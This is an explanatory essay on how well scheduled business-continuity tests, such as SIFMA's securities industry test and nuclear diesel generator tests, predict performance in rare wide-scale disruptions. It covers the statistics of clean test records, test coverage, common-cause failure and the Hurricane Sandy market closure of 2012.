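# Do scheduled contingency tests reveal how industries fail in rare, large-scale disruptions?

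## What is a scheduled contingency test, and what is it for?

A contingency test is a rehearsal in which an organisation tries out its plan for working without its usual systems, buildings or staff. Banks, stock exchanges, power companies, hospitals and governments all hold them. Most are scheduled, meaning that participants know the date in advance. In one of the larger tests, on Saturday, October 24, 2026, securities firms logged in from backup sites and sent dummy orders to the exchanges, which returned simulated trade reports.

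The plan for the day, *Securities Industry Business Continuity Test* (2025), came from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the trade body for US brokers, investment banks and asset managers. It gave participants a window from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. In the sample script, a firm submits two orders for each of several designated securities, using real symbols and real accounts, and the exchanges purge the test data before trading opens on Monday. Firms received their scripts ahead of time, and SIFMA proposed two earlier Saturdays for checking connections. SIFMA called the exercise a test of market connectivity and "not a full test of internal systems". On October 26 it announced that the test had been a success, with more than 90 entities taking part.

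How much that success says about a real emergency depends on what the participants operated that morning, and on what they wanted from it.

### The types of test

Emergency planners roughly rank their tests from discussion to action. At the discussion end is the tabletop exercise, in which people talk through their response to an imagined emergency without operating any equipment. A facilitator presents the scenario, sometimes adding complications through a written message or a simulated phone call, and the players work out who would do what. On September 3, 2026, for instance, senior officials from five US and UK authorities held a tabletop exercise on the failure of a clearing house, a firm that stands between the buyers and sellers in a market and guarantees their trades (US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Joint Readout of Principals' Meeting of U.S. and UK Authorities*, 2026).

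Tabletop exercises are cheap and need not run in real time, so a group can work through several days of an emergency in an afternoon. They are good at exposing confusion over responsibilities, such as two agencies that each expect the other to warn the hospitals. They cannot reveal equipment faults, such as a dead phone line between the two agencies.

A drill practises a single function, usually inside one organisation. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions* gives evacuation as an example. Some drills span an industry. In November 2025, according to *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation*, 38 clearing houses around the world rehearsed the default of the same hypothetical member at the same time, up from 32 in 2023. They practised hedging the member's positions, auctioning them off and communicating with everyone involved. A drill leaves out everything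 else that would be happening during a real event. A team that runs a good auction in a quiet week may have other urgent work to do when markets are falling.

A functional test goes further, because staff operate some or all of the backup equipment or procedures. They start the generator, restore the database from its copy, or carry out a failover, which means switching work from a failed system to its backup. FEMA uses the similar term "functional exercise" for something different, mainly a real-time rehearsal for managers in which the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, also confines functional exercises to a simulated environment. It reserves the word "test" for trying out the systems themselves, for example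 by cutting the power to one. An organisation can therefore complete a successful functional exercise without learning whether its generator starts.

The October securities test is a partial functional test. Real messages travel over real backup links, but the test leaves out much of what lies behind those links. For example, some exchanges run several "hot" sites at once and rely on traffic shifting automatically if one fails. The surest way to find out whether the traffic shifts is to shut a site down, but *2025 Securities Industry Business Continuity Test* (2026), SIFMA's summary of that year's results, states that the test did not require this.

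A full-scale exercise involves many organisations and most parts of the plan. People and vehicles go to a scene and act, under time pressure, as if the incident were real. There are no real casualties or customers, and the exercise is expensive and therefore rare. According to *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020), English hospitals must hold at least a communication exercise every six months and a tabletop exercise every year. The more realistic forms, a major live exercise and a command post exercise (a rehearsal for the people in charge), are required only every three years.

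A live test is a functional test that carries real customers or real load. For example, a bank runs one when it serves its customers from its backup data centre for a day. It differs from the "live exercise" of British emergency planning, which *Exercising Best Practice* (2024), a set of annexes to UK government guidance, describes as a close replication of real events. A live test leaves out less of a real disruption than any other type of test, but the organisation still normally picks the day and keeps its main system ready to take the work back. It also does the most harm when it goes wrong, because real customers lose service, so organisations have a reasonable motive to avoid it.

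Labels in news reports and press releases are a poor guide to what a test involved. Investment Executive's *Stress test*, a trade-press report, used that phrase for the 2025 securities test, which, according to SIFMA, was not meant to simulate any specific real event. In the British annexes, a "stress test" is a discussion similar to a tabletop exercise but more adversarial. It is better to ask which equipment ran, who ran it, and how much work it handled.

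### Three purposes

The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) tells planners that the most important question to ask at the outset is what the exercise is for. Older UK government guidance on business continuity lists three purposes: validating existing arrangements, training staff, and testing that procedures and systems work. For judging how well a test predicts, a slightly different list is more useful: looking for faults, training staff, and showing others that one is prepared. Looking for faults covers both validating and testing, and the older list omits showing preparedness, which matters a great deal in practice.

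Engineers use a scheduled contingency test to find hidden faults. A hidden fault is a defect in a backup, such as a wrong network setting on a standby server, that stays unnoticed until someone uses the backup, because the main system keeps running. The problems SIFMA lists from the 2025 securities test include connection failures and configuration errors at firms, and trouble starting backup systems at one of the organisations they were connecting to. A test that finds a fault has succeeded for this purpose. How well a test finds faults depends on its test coverage, the share of possible hidden faults that it would reveal. A tabletop exercise has almost no coverage of equipment faults, though it may do well at finding faults in a written plan.

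Skryabina and colleagues describe two benefits of exercises: staff learn the plan by working through it, and the organisation learns where the plan has gaps. An exercise can provide one benefit without the other. Staff can practise well on a simulator without the organisation learning anything about the real equipment, and if the participants have never seen the plan, an exercise mostly measures their confusion. The Emergency Planning College (2016), the Cabinet Office's training centre, therefore says the first principle of exercising is to train people before exercising the plan.

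The remaining purpose is to show regulators, customers and trading partners that a firm is ready for a disruption. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, three US regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the SEC, set out what they expected of the financial industry in the *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices* (2003). The paper calls for a high level of confidence, "through ongoing use or robust testing", that backup arrangements work. It adds that customers and counterparties increasingly expect firms to show that they could keep operating.

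Some of this evidence comes from compulsory tests. SIFMA explained in 2020 that an SEC rule, Regulation SCI, requires exchanges and similar bodies to test their recovery plans every year with members they designate. Ready Scotland's *Exercise guidance* points to comparable duties in Britain for emergency responders, nuclear sites, airports and plants that handle dangerous substances. Other evidence is closer to advertising. The market data company dxFeed (2026) issued a press release that called its switch to backup systems in the 2025 securities test "flawless" and presented the result as a sign of its resilience.

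For this last purpose the ideal result is no faults, which is nearly the opposite of what the engineer hopes for. The way SIFMA counted its 2025 results shows how one test can serve one purpose and fail another. About 100 securities firms and more than 80 market organisations made roughly 1,100 connections, and about 98% of test transactions succeeded. SIFMA counted a connection as successful even if the participants ran into a problem, as long as they corrected it before the test window closed.

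Suppose a firm's backup server fails to connect at 9:10 because of a wrong setting, and its engineers fix it by 10:30. The firm has repaired a hidden fault and its engineers have had some practice. But the published figure counts this firm the same as one whose backup worked at the first attempt, so 98% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a backup will work when suddenly needed. If the firm had suddenly needed its backup, it would have been cut off for at least 80 minutes. The earlier practice dates have a similar effect, since a fault that engineers repair in September never reaches the October count. Repairing faults early is sensible, and SIFMA itself recommends thorough pre-testing because it makes the test day run more efficiently, but it also makes the result weaker evidence about a day nobody has prepared for.

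The two camps also judge a clean result differently, though each can be right about its own purpose. SIFMA treats it as a forecast, concluding that years of "extremely positive" results underscore the industry's ability to operate through adverse conditions. The Cabinet Office does not, and warns that an exercise that shows a perfect plan was probably a wasted opportunity to exercise something else.

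### The bad day

Scheduled tests prepare an organisation for a real demand, which is an unplanned event in which it needs its backup. Most real demands are small. A cable failure might shut one office while staff, suppliers and neighbouring firms are unaffected and can help. In its summary, SIFMA assumes something like this when it judges that firms could fix the faults left over in 2025 fairly quickly in a real event "with full resources".

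A wide-scale disruption hits many organisations, or a whole region, at the same time and leaves them without their full resources. For financial firms, the Federal Reserve, OCC and SEC define it as a severe disruption of transport, telecommunications, power or other critical infrastructure across a metropolitan area and the communities tied to it. Their definition also covers a mass evacuation, or any event that makes people within normal commuting range of its origin unreachable, who may include the engineer who fixed the server by 10:30.

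The other danger is common-cause failure, the loss of several backups to one shared cause. If a main site and its backup each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being down on a given day, and the causes are unrelated, both will be down on about one day in ten thousand. If both draw power from the same substation, a fault there takes out both, so they will be down together more often than that. The regulators therefore want backup sites that do not share transport, telecommunications, water or electricity with the main site, and that can run even when the main site's staff cannot travel.

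This costs money and sometimes performance. Some firms copy each transaction to both sites simultaneously, which limits how far apart the sites can be. Commenters on the regulators' draft also worried that firms were relying on a small number of commercial recovery facilities, often concentrated in the same places. A firm that tests alone on a quiet Saturday will find its rented desks free, but it learns little about a day when every other client of the facility turns up as well.

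Wide-scale disruptions are hard to learn from because they are rare and each differs from the last: a flood may follow a power cut. Suppose one strikes a given industry every ten years. Ten years of annual tests would then give ten results but only one event to check them against, and by then the software, the sites and many of the staff would have changed. While the 2003 paper was being drafted, some commenters asked the regulators to specify the likely events and how long they would last, suggesting 5, 10 or 30 days, while others thought this unnecessary. The final definition gives no duration. In health care, Skryabina and colleagues say there is little evidence on whether exercises improve the response to mass casualty incidents because such incidents are rare and unpredictable. They judged the few earlier studies to be mostly descriptive and weak in method.

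To find out whether passing the test predicts how an organisation will do in a real disruption, we would need to compare organisations caught in the same wide-scale disruption. The comparison would show whether, and by how much, those that had passed their tests kept working more often than those that had failed or never tested. If nearly everyone passes, there are few failures to compare with. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for the securities industry test, because SIFMA publishes only the totals and keeps each firm's result confidential.

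## How much does a record of passed tests prove?

Suppose a securities firm published results showing that it had tested its backup site once a year for twenty years and passed every time. Few organisations could produce a record that good. The backup could still have a fairly high chance of failing when the firm needs it, partly because twenty tests is a small sample and partly because of what the tests leave out.

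### Twenty clean tests

Suppose the backup has the same chance p of failing on every use, and each test is a fair and independent trial. The chance of passing n tests in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A backup that fails half the time would pass twenty in a row about once in a million attempts, so a record of twenty passes all but rules out a failure rate that high. A backup with a 5% chance of failure would pass all twenty 36% of the time, so the same record is only weak evidence against a 5% failure rate.

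By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time, and treat anything higher as implausible. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After twenty clean annual tests, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure per use is still about 14%. The limit is 26% after ten clean tests and 3% after a hundred. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n, the number of clean tests, is reasonably large. Getting it below 1% takes 299 clean tests, which is about 25 years of monthly testing or three centuries of annual testing.

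The 14% limit is a worst case, and the backup may be much more reliable. An engineer who knows the equipment and has seen hundreds of similar units work would be right to guess a far lower figure. But most of that confidence comes from the other units, and very little from the twenty tests.

The calculation favors the firm because it treats all twenty tests as trials of the same systems and staff, although both will have changed over the years. If only the last three tests involved the present system, the limit is 63%.

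### Faults that the test does not reach

The calculation also assumes that a test is as demanding as a real emergency. Standard reliability arithmetic shows why dropping that assumption changes the result more than adding tests does.

Suppose hidden faults appear in an idle backup at random moments, at an average rate of λ per year, and a test every T years finds all of them, after which staff make repairs. A fault is equally likely to appear at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for T/2 years. The backup is therefore broken for a fraction λT/2 of the time, which is also the chance that it is broken when an emergency arrives at a random moment.

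Now suppose the test has coverage c, meaning that it reveals only that share of possible faults. The remaining share, 1 − c, builds up until a full overhaul, every L years, finds everything. The chance of finding the backup broken becomes

P ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

The approximation works when faults are rare within each interval. Suppose a backup develops a fault once in twenty years on average (λ = 0.05), a monthly test reveals 90% of faults, and the backup is overhauled every ten years. The first term is then about 0.002 and the second 0.025, for a total of about 0.027. Faults that the test cannot reveal account for 93% of the total. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

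| Change | Chance that the backup is broken when needed |
|---|---|
| None (monthly test, 90% coverage, overhaul every 10 years) | 2.7% |
| Test once a year | 4.8% |
| Test every week | 2.5% |
| Overhaul every 5 years | 1.4% |
| Raise coverage to 99% | 0.5% |

Testing monthly instead of annually helps a lot. Going from monthly to weekly quadruples the work and barely changes the result, but a test that reaches more of the system cuts the risk by more than 80%.

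The formula also shows how the 3/n limit can understate the chance of failure in an emergency, which is what the organisation wanted to know. This backup goes through 120 monthly tests in the ten years between overhauls and has roughly a 64% chance of passing them all. If it does, an analyst will calculate an upper limit of 2.5%, which is correct for the chance of failing the next test. But just before the overhaul, the chance that the backup has a fault the tests can't detect is about 5%, twice that limit.

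### Tests that nearly everyone passes

A pass is informative only if an unprepared firm would probably have failed. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a pass multiplies the odds that a firm is ready by the pass rate of ready firms divided by that of unready firms.

Suppose 99% of ready firms pass a certain test and 90% of unready firms pass it too, so ready firms are only 1.1 times as likely to pass. An outsider who starts out thinking a firm has a 50% chance of being ready should raise that to 52% if it passes. A failure would be much stronger evidence, because unready firms fail ten times as often as ready ones, and the 50% would drop to 9%. Passing a harder test, which 80% of ready firms and 20% of unready ones pass, would raise the 50% to 80%, but that test would also fail one ready firm in five.

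Ten passes on the easy test would raise the belief to 72% if each test had an independent chance of exposing a fault. But a firm whose fault lies in a system the test doesn't cover will pass each year for the same reason, so later passes add almost nothing to the first.

Outsiders rarely know how often ready and unready firms pass a test. They can only guess for SIFMA's 2025 test, but firms had all morning to repair a faulty connection, so unready firms probably did not fail much more often than ready ones.

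### Where analysts have counted both tests and emergencies

For most backups, nobody knows what share of faults the tests catch, because a fault that a test misses isn't in the test record. Measuring that share means comparing test results with how the equipment performs when it is actually needed. The comparison is possible only for types of equipment that many organisations test often and sometimes have to use, and whose failures they report to a common standard.

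The emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants come close to this. When a plant loses its normal supply of electricity, the generators have to start automatically and power the equipment that shuts the reactor down safely. In 2022 the industry's 234 main emergency generators had to start 3,868 times, about 17 times each, and typically more than 95% of these demands are tests. Nuclear risk analysts have long worried about whether failure rates that come largely from tests predict how often generators fail in real emergencies.

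Ma (2023) checked this for 2003 to 2022 in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, written at Idaho National Laboratory, which analyses reactor data for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ma selected the occasions when the supply to a safety circuit had really failed, excluding those where a generator started but had no load to carry. Ma then used the failure rates recommended for the regulator's risk models to simulate 1,000 times how many failures would occur in the same number of real demands, and checked whether the actual count was typical of the simulated counts.

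| What the generator had to do | Real demands | Failures | Failures expected | Highest real failure rate the count allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 597 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 times the expected rate |
| Take up the load and run for an hour | 347 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 times |
| Keep running after the first hour | 5,346 hours | 4 | 6.3 | 1.5 times |

On every line, the generators did slightly better than the recommended rates predicted, and Ma judged all three results consistent with those rates. The expected figures also include the real demands, but those are too small a part of the data to matter much.

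The last column, which is not from Ma, applies the 95% reasoning above to the counts. Even twenty years of national data leave some uncertainty. If generators failed to start twice as often in emergencies as in tests, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing 597 starts without a failure. The figure for long runs is the most certain because the generators had many chances to break down over 5,346 hours.

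No single plant could make this comparison for itself, because the 597 real starts average roughly one per generator every eight years. Pooling data from the whole industry provides enough starts but can hide unreliable machines. When Ma split the generators by manufacturer, the seven machines from two small makers had 63 failures in total, compared with about 21 predicted from the industry average.

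### What the tests left out

An earlier Idaho study, *Emergency Diesel Generator Power System Reliability 1987–1993* (Grant, Poloski and colleagues, 1996), was stricter about what should count as a test. It excluded monthly tests from its estimates. Those tests do not exercise the automatic start circuit or the sequencer, which connects the plant's emergency equipment in stages to avoid overloading the engine. The study kept the fuller test that plants run about every 18 months, which simulates a loss of power and includes a 24-hour run under load.

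In this fuller test, the generators failed about as often on test starts (17 of 1,364, or 1.2%) as on real ones (2 of 181, or 1.1%). But 16 of the 27 failures during the long test runs came after the first half hour, and many of the leaks and loose parts appeared only after more than an hour of running. Grant and colleagues point out that the monthly test may not last long enough to expose these problems. In the formula above, the monthly test has the lower coverage, and the 18-month test corresponds to the overhaul.

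The kinds of failure also differed. Test failures typically came from blown fuses, faulty relays, leaks and loose components. In real demands, several generators stopped because temperature or pressure switches in their automatic shutdown circuits tripped intermittently. In about half of those cases, staff never found a cause and restarted the machine. The difference may be chance, since there were so few real failures, but similar failure rates can come from different faults.

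A larger gap between tests and real demands came from maintenance rather than faults. The generator was out of service for maintenance in 3 of 112 real demands at reactors that were not shut down, and in 8 of 83 at reactors that were. Test records cannot include this kind of failure, because staff do not test a generator while it is under maintenance.

Grant and colleagues estimated a 4.4% chance that a generator would fail to deliver eight hours of emergency power, and attributed about 70% of that to maintenance. They assumed that operators would get some failed generators running again. Without that assumption, the chance of failure was 6.9%, and maintenance accounted for 45% of it. In both cases, maintenance had a large effect on whether reactors met official targets. Of 19 reactors with a reliability target of 97.5%, 18 met it if maintenance was ignored, and none did if it was counted.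 The regulator had based its target on generators being out for maintenance 0.7% of the time, but the actual figure was about 3%.

The gap has since narrowed but not closed. According to the industry averages that Ma lists, a generator is out of service for tests or maintenance about 1.5% of the time and has a 0.2% chance of failing to start. Adding up Ma's averages for an eight-hour emergency gives a failure chance of about 2.9%, half of it from generators that were already out of service when the emergency began.

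Any organisation that chooses its own test dates gets a record that makes it look better prepared than it is. A bank, for example, will not schedule a failover test for the weekend when it is replacing disks in its backup data centre. A real outage may well happen that weekend, and the bank's test record will not show what would happen then.

### Why the match holds for nuclear diesels

Leaving maintenance aside, the diesel record is still about the best evidence that scheduled tests can predict real performance, partly because the real demand is simple and much the same every time. Whether a storm or a blown transformer has cut the supply, the generator has to start, take up its load and keep running. The 18-month test checks all of this on the real machine. It still differs from a real outage, because during the 24-hour run the generator works in parallel with the grid rather than alone.

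The industry also has data from more than 105,000 attempts to start its main generators between 1998 and 2022. The generators failed 282 times, so analysts can estimate the failure rate with some precision instead of only setting an upper limit. They define failure strictly. In Ma's data, a generator that takes more than 20 seconds to start has failed, even if it then runs perfectly. Grant and colleagues recorded each failure separately from whether operators managed to restart the machine. SIFMA, by contrast, counts a connection as successful once somebody has fixed it.

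Most diesel faults affect one machine at a time. A worn relay in one plant is unrelated to a leaking pipe in another, so a hundred such faults provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

Few contingency tests in other industries have these advantages. A stock exchange's failover depends on software that changes every few weeks, on hundreds of member firms connecting correctly, and on staff making judgements under pressure, but the exchange may test it only once or twice a year. The diesel result is not evidence that tests work in industries like this.

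### Ordinary standby generators

How well test records match performance in an emergency depends on what people measure, even for the same kind of machine. Planners usually judge the smaller diesel generators at hospitals, airports, offices and military bases by an annual failure rate. *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security* (Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket, 2020), a study for the US Department of Defense, concludes that this is the wrong measure for predicting performance in a power cut, because a standby generator is switched off for nearly the whole year. The annual rate mostly reflects how often people ran the machine, and it doesn't separate failures to start from failures per hour of running.

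Figures from Marqusee and colleagues show how misleading a record of passed tests can be. In a data set of 239 well-maintained generators, a machine ran for an average of 1,662 hours between breakdowns. If its owner ran it for half an hour each month, or six hours a year, it would break down while running about once in 277 years on average. In a two-week power cut, the same machine would have nearly a one-in-five chance of stopping. Marqusee and colleagues put its overall reliability over two weeks at about 80%. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* (2020), a related journal article from the same laboratory, describes the commonly used measures as "inadequate to predict the performance during a grid outage".

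Monthly tests understate how much poor maintenance reduces a generator's reliability. Marqusee and colleagues based their figures for badly maintained machines on a survey of 147 generators in Hong Kong, which failed to start 1.65% of the time and ran for an average of only 61 hours between breakdowns. About 80% of such generators would start and run for 12 hours, but most would not last two days. On the same figures, each still has about a 74% chance of passing a year of half-hour monthly tests, compared with 98% for a well-maintained one.

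These real pass rates can be used in Bayes' rule. If an inspector thinks a generator is equally likely to be well or badly maintained, twelve clean monthly tests should raise the inspector's confidence that it is well maintained from 50% to only 57%. A single 48-hour run under load, if the generator passes, would raise it to 68%. Neither result is decisive, and the inspector would probably learn more from the maintenance log than from either.

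The two-week figures are less certain than the short ones. Marqusee and colleagues assume that a running generator is as likely to fail in its hundredth hour as in its first. Grant and colleagues found that diesel generators at nuclear plants failed at a rate of 2.5% per hour in the first half hour, 0.2% per hour over the next half day, and less after that. If small generators behave similarly, the constant rate may overstate the risk of failure in long outages, although the nuclear runs lasted only 24 hours and don't show what happens in the second week. The comparison between good and bad maintenance is also rough, because it uses different generators in different places, and Marqusee and colleagues call the Hong Kong data only one example of poor practice.

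They also assume that nobody repairs a broken generator during the outage. In normal times, a repair takes about 37 hours on average, including the wait for parts and technicians. In a wide-scale disruption, technicians are likely to have many other customers and may be unable to reach them.

### Backups that fail together

So far we have considered each generator's failure on its own. Organisations that cannot accept a 1% chance of failure usually buy a second backup, which cuts the risk of having no backup power to 0.01% if the two fail for unrelated reasons.

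Suppose instead that one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both backups, such as a batch of contaminated fuel. The chance of a shared failure is then a tenth of 1%, or 0.1%. The chance that both fail separately adds less than 0.01%, so the total is about 0.1%, more than ten times the figure for independent backups. A third backup exposed to the same fuel would hardly lower the total. Testing each backup separately would confirm the 1% failure rate but would not show how many of those failures have a shared cause.

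For diesel generators at nuclear plants, the shared fraction appears to be much smaller. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, estimated that 0.3% to 1.6% of failure events in a pair of generators affected both. Even a fraction this small matters when each generator is reliable. A generator fails to start about 2.2 times in a thousand, so two independent generators would both fail about 5 times in a million. On one of Degonish's central estimates, a shared cause stops both from starting about 19 times in a million. Shared causes would thus make up less than 1% of start failures but about four-fifths of the chance that neither generator starts.

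The estimates vary partly because of how plants test. Plants normally test one generator at a time so that another stays ready, and if one fails they must check the other within 24 hours. A shared fault therefore has two chances to show up in each round of tests, one for each machine, while a fault in a single generator has only one. An analyst who treats the results as if both machines had run at once will overstate the shared fraction by about half in some cases and by a factor of two in others. Degonish compares this to a well-known probability paradox in which a question has no definite answer until someone specifies how to draw the random sample.

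The underlying data are also very thin. Degonish had six shared events, several of them partial, and nearly 500 independent failures. Grant and colleagues found four shared events, all in tests, and none in the 39 real emergencies that called on more than one generator at a plant. By the formula for clean records, 39 emergencies without a shared event are still consistent with a chance of shared failure as high as 7%.

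Analysts therefore rely on models for whole systems. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, calculated the chance that the emergency power system fails during a 24-hour loss of grid power at each of 93 US reactors. The chance averaged 0.30% where either of two generators would be enough, 0.13% with three generators, and 0.04% with four or more. On the industry averages, a single generator has almost a 5% chance of failing over 24 hours, so if failures were independent, each additional generator should cut the risk about twentyfold. In the models, it cuts the risk by a factor of two or three. Common-cause failure between the diesels explains only part of this difference, because the plants differ in other ways and the models include cooling and electrical equipment that several generators may share. Whatever the cause, a plant gains much less from its third and fourth generators than you would expect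 from their separate test results.

All of these estimates come from faults that turn up in ordinary years. Marqusee and colleagues exclude generators destroyed by flooding, arguing that the risk depends on the site and that sensible planning can avoid it. That is reasonable for comparing generators, but flooding is one of the main ways a widespread disruption disables many backups at once, as it did at New York hospitals in 2012.

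On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on the coast of Japan. Its diesel generators started, as expected after years of tests. Within an hour, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled nearly all of them, along with much of the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Repeating start tests in dry conditions could not show whether the generators would survive a flood. Engineers could have assessed that risk by checking the height of the sea wall and the position of the generators.

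## How well did Wall Street's tests predict its performance in Hurricane Sandy?

On Saturday, October 27, 2012, the US securities industry held its annual test of backup sites and connections. According to press reports that the SEC cited the following March, the test found nothing that would prevent the markets from opening on their backup systems. The stock markets did not open on Monday, as Hurricane Sandy approached New York, or on Tuesday. It was the first time since the blizzard of 1888 that weather had stopped trading for two days in a row.

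Many months can pass between an annual test and a real emergency. Wall Street's test was on a Saturday and the emergency came two days later, so Sandy is an unusually close check on what the test had measured.

### What the industry test measures

The industry began these tests in 2003. SIFMA, which now leads them, uses much the same format each year. It published a success rate of about 98% for 2025, counting connections that needed a repair during the morning as successes.

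That figure covers only firms that chose to take part. Participation is voluntary and SIFMA keeps each firm's result secret, so a firm that doubts its backup can stay away without its customers noticing. SIFMA's count of connections also fell from about 2,000 in 2020 to about 1,100 in 2025, with about 100 firms each time. This may be because exchanges now run compulsory tests on the same day, and firms that take part in an exchange's compulsory test do not also register to test with that exchange under SIFMA's programme.

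SIFMA counts a test connection as valid if either the firm or the exchange is working from a backup site. A broker in its backup office can therefore pass by connecting to an exchange's main data centre, although a storm over New York could force both onto backups at once. Test orders also don't go through every step of a real trade. In 2025 the organisations that clear and settle share trades joined only the compulsory tests, and SIFMA expected Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, not to take part in the 2026 test.

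Participants get plenty of notice. According to SIFMA's *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test*, registration for the 2026 test opened in July, and exchanges sent out scripts on September 14, forty days before the test. Three coordination calls followed, and final instructions went out on October 19. Each firm decides how many people to bring, with no minimum, and exchanges may stay open past the 1 p.m. finish to help anyone still having problems.

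These are sensible arrangements for finding bad connections. SIFMA reports that the same kinds of problem come up every year, but at different organisations. Presumably firms repair the faults the test reveals and new ones appear elsewhere. If so, a clean result in October is out of date by the spring. But the test does not simulate any particular event, and participants do not have to decide whether to switch to a backup, because SIFMA made that decision for them when it picked the date.

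### The plan to trade without the floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own plan for losing its trading floor in lower Manhattan. In December 2009 the SEC approved an NYSE rule that allows an exchange official, in an emergency, to move all trading to Arca, an electronic market owned by the same parent company. Arca would then accept and execute orders on the NYSE's behalf.

By 2012 only about 21% of trading in NYSE-listed shares took place on the NYSE itself, down from 83% in 2001. But the exchange remained important because it ran the auctions that open and close the day's trading in those shares, and many mutual funds and data vendors used its prices in their calculations.

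The NYSE tested the plan on March 31, 2012, as Fin24 reported, but had never used it live. Press reports cited by the SEC indicated that many of the exchange's members did not take part in the March test, so they would be trying the plan for the first time in live trading.

### Sunday, October 28, 2012

The fullest account of that evening is a Bloomberg News story in Treasury & Risk, which relies heavily on anonymous accounts of private calls. Shortly after 4 p.m., with part of New York under a mandatory evacuation order, the exchange's owner, NYSE Euronext, announced that it would close the floor and use the Arca plan on Monday. About an hour later its chief operating officer, Larry Leibowitz, said the company was acting out of an "abundance of caution" for its staff, traders and clients.

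At 6:30 p.m. the exchange held a conference call, and its biggest customers opposed the plan, saying the risk of malfunctions was too high. Some questioned whether firms should have to switch, at a few hours' notice and with skeleton staffs, to systems that nobody had tested recently or adequately. Five people with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the plan would in effect have forced banks and brokers to send programmers into the city that night to write and test code. Institutional Investor reports that by then the wind was rising and the subway was closing.

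Just before 7 p.m. SIFMA recommended that bond trading stop at noon on Monday. At 7:30 it hosted a call about the stock market, which at least 100 people joined by one participant's count. The banks and brokers unanimously pressed for a full closure. SEC officials and the operators of futures exchanges took part in two smaller calls at 8:30 and 9:30. At about 11 p.m., after the storm forecasts had worsened, the exchanges announced that they would not open, ending the NYSE's plan after almost seven hours.

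The closure also covered exchanges that had no trading floor to protect. Nasdaq and BATS, an electronic exchange company based in Kansas, were both ready to open on Monday. Chris Isaacson, the chief operating officer of BATS, told Institutional Investor that opening only part of an interconnected market made no sense. The NYSE ran the opening and closing auctions for its listed shares and was responsible for sending out the circuit breakers that pause trading in a share whose price moves too fast. Rival exchanges were not fully confident that Arca could handle the auctions.

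On Tuesday, while the markets were still shut, the exchanges did the testing that brokers had wanted. Arca ran practice opening and closing auctions between 8 a.m. and noon, and Nasdaq ran its real trading system in test mode. If the floor had stayed closed, the NYSE would have used the Arca plan on Wednesday. But the building, where some three dozen executives and support staff had camped since Monday, was undamaged, and the exchange reopened the floor instead.

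Much of downtown Manhattan still had no power, so the NYSE ran on its own backup generators for the first time, according to MPR News' *Wall Street back in business after storm shutdown* (2012). The generators worked, unlike those at some of the city's hospitals. Institutional Investor's *New Yorkers go back to business but storm effects linger* reports that about a fifth of the usual staff were present. Trading volume that day was 7% above its three-month average. The storm therefore tested the exchange's generators under real conditions, but the Arca plan was never used for real orders.

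### Was the plan badly tested, or was closing prudent?

People in the industry gave both explanations, and some believed both. In one interview, Isaacson said that some of the contingency planning had been "simply inadequate" and that closing had been the right decision.

The complaints on the 6:30 call are the main evidence that testing was at fault. The exchange's largest customers did not trust a plan that many members had never tried. Joe Mecane, the NYSE's head of US equities, said people were afraid because the plan would be running live for the first time and because they realised that the exchange itself thought it unsafe to send staff downtown. Even a flawless test in March would have given little statistical reassurance, because by the formula for clean records, the 95% upper limit on the plan's chance of failure would still have been 95%.

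The argument for closing does not depend on how good the tests were. Closing for two days did known and limited harm, while a disorderly opening could have done lasting harm to a market that had already been through a summer of technical failures. Sang Lee, of the consulting firm Aite Group, said there was little reason to take the risk when the whole Northeast corridor was closing. No test of the Arca plan could have brought traders to their offices. Mark Turner of the broker Instinet thought the electronic exchanges could have opened, but said that with people unable to get to work the market would have been very thin, and thin markets are prone to wild price moves.

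Safety can explain why the NYSE closed its floor, but the Arca plan was made for that situation. Safety can explain the wider closure only if it includes the safety of brokers' staff, which is where the two explanations overlap. Leibowitz said the plan required little new from the industry because the exchange would redirect most orders to Arca behind the scenes, but brokers said they would have to send programmers into the city.

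Fuller testing would have removed part of the reason for closing, whether the brokers or Leibowitz was right. If the brokers were, much of the danger to staff came from changes that they could have made and tested months earlier. If Leibowitz was, the brokers had misunderstood the plan, and a test that they all joined would have corrected the misunderstanding. *Why the NYSE flip flopped on electronic trading* (Gandel, 2012) suggests that reluctance also played a part, because the NYSE was willing to prove it could run electronically but other powerful firms and regulators were not.

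Closing was probably a sound decision given what people knew on Sunday night, but they knew little about the plan, partly because few of them had tested it.

Nobody went on to use the connections checked in Saturday's industry test, so the storm did not prove the results wrong. The test's weakness was that firms could pass it and still lack the confidence to rely on their backups. In the months after the storm, SEC staff learned from market participants that many had already tested their connections to backup sites but had remained uncomfortable about switching to them. SIFMA's summary of the 2025 test still treats a high success rate as evidence that the industry can operate through adverse conditions, even though the industry decided in 2012, a day after a clean test, that it could not.

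### Regulation SCI

For more than twenty years, the SEC oversaw exchanges' technology through a voluntary inspection programme. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the SEC make its guidelines compulsory. The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), or Regulation SCI, did this for exchanges, clearing agencies, the larger alternative trading systems and the processors that publish combined market prices.

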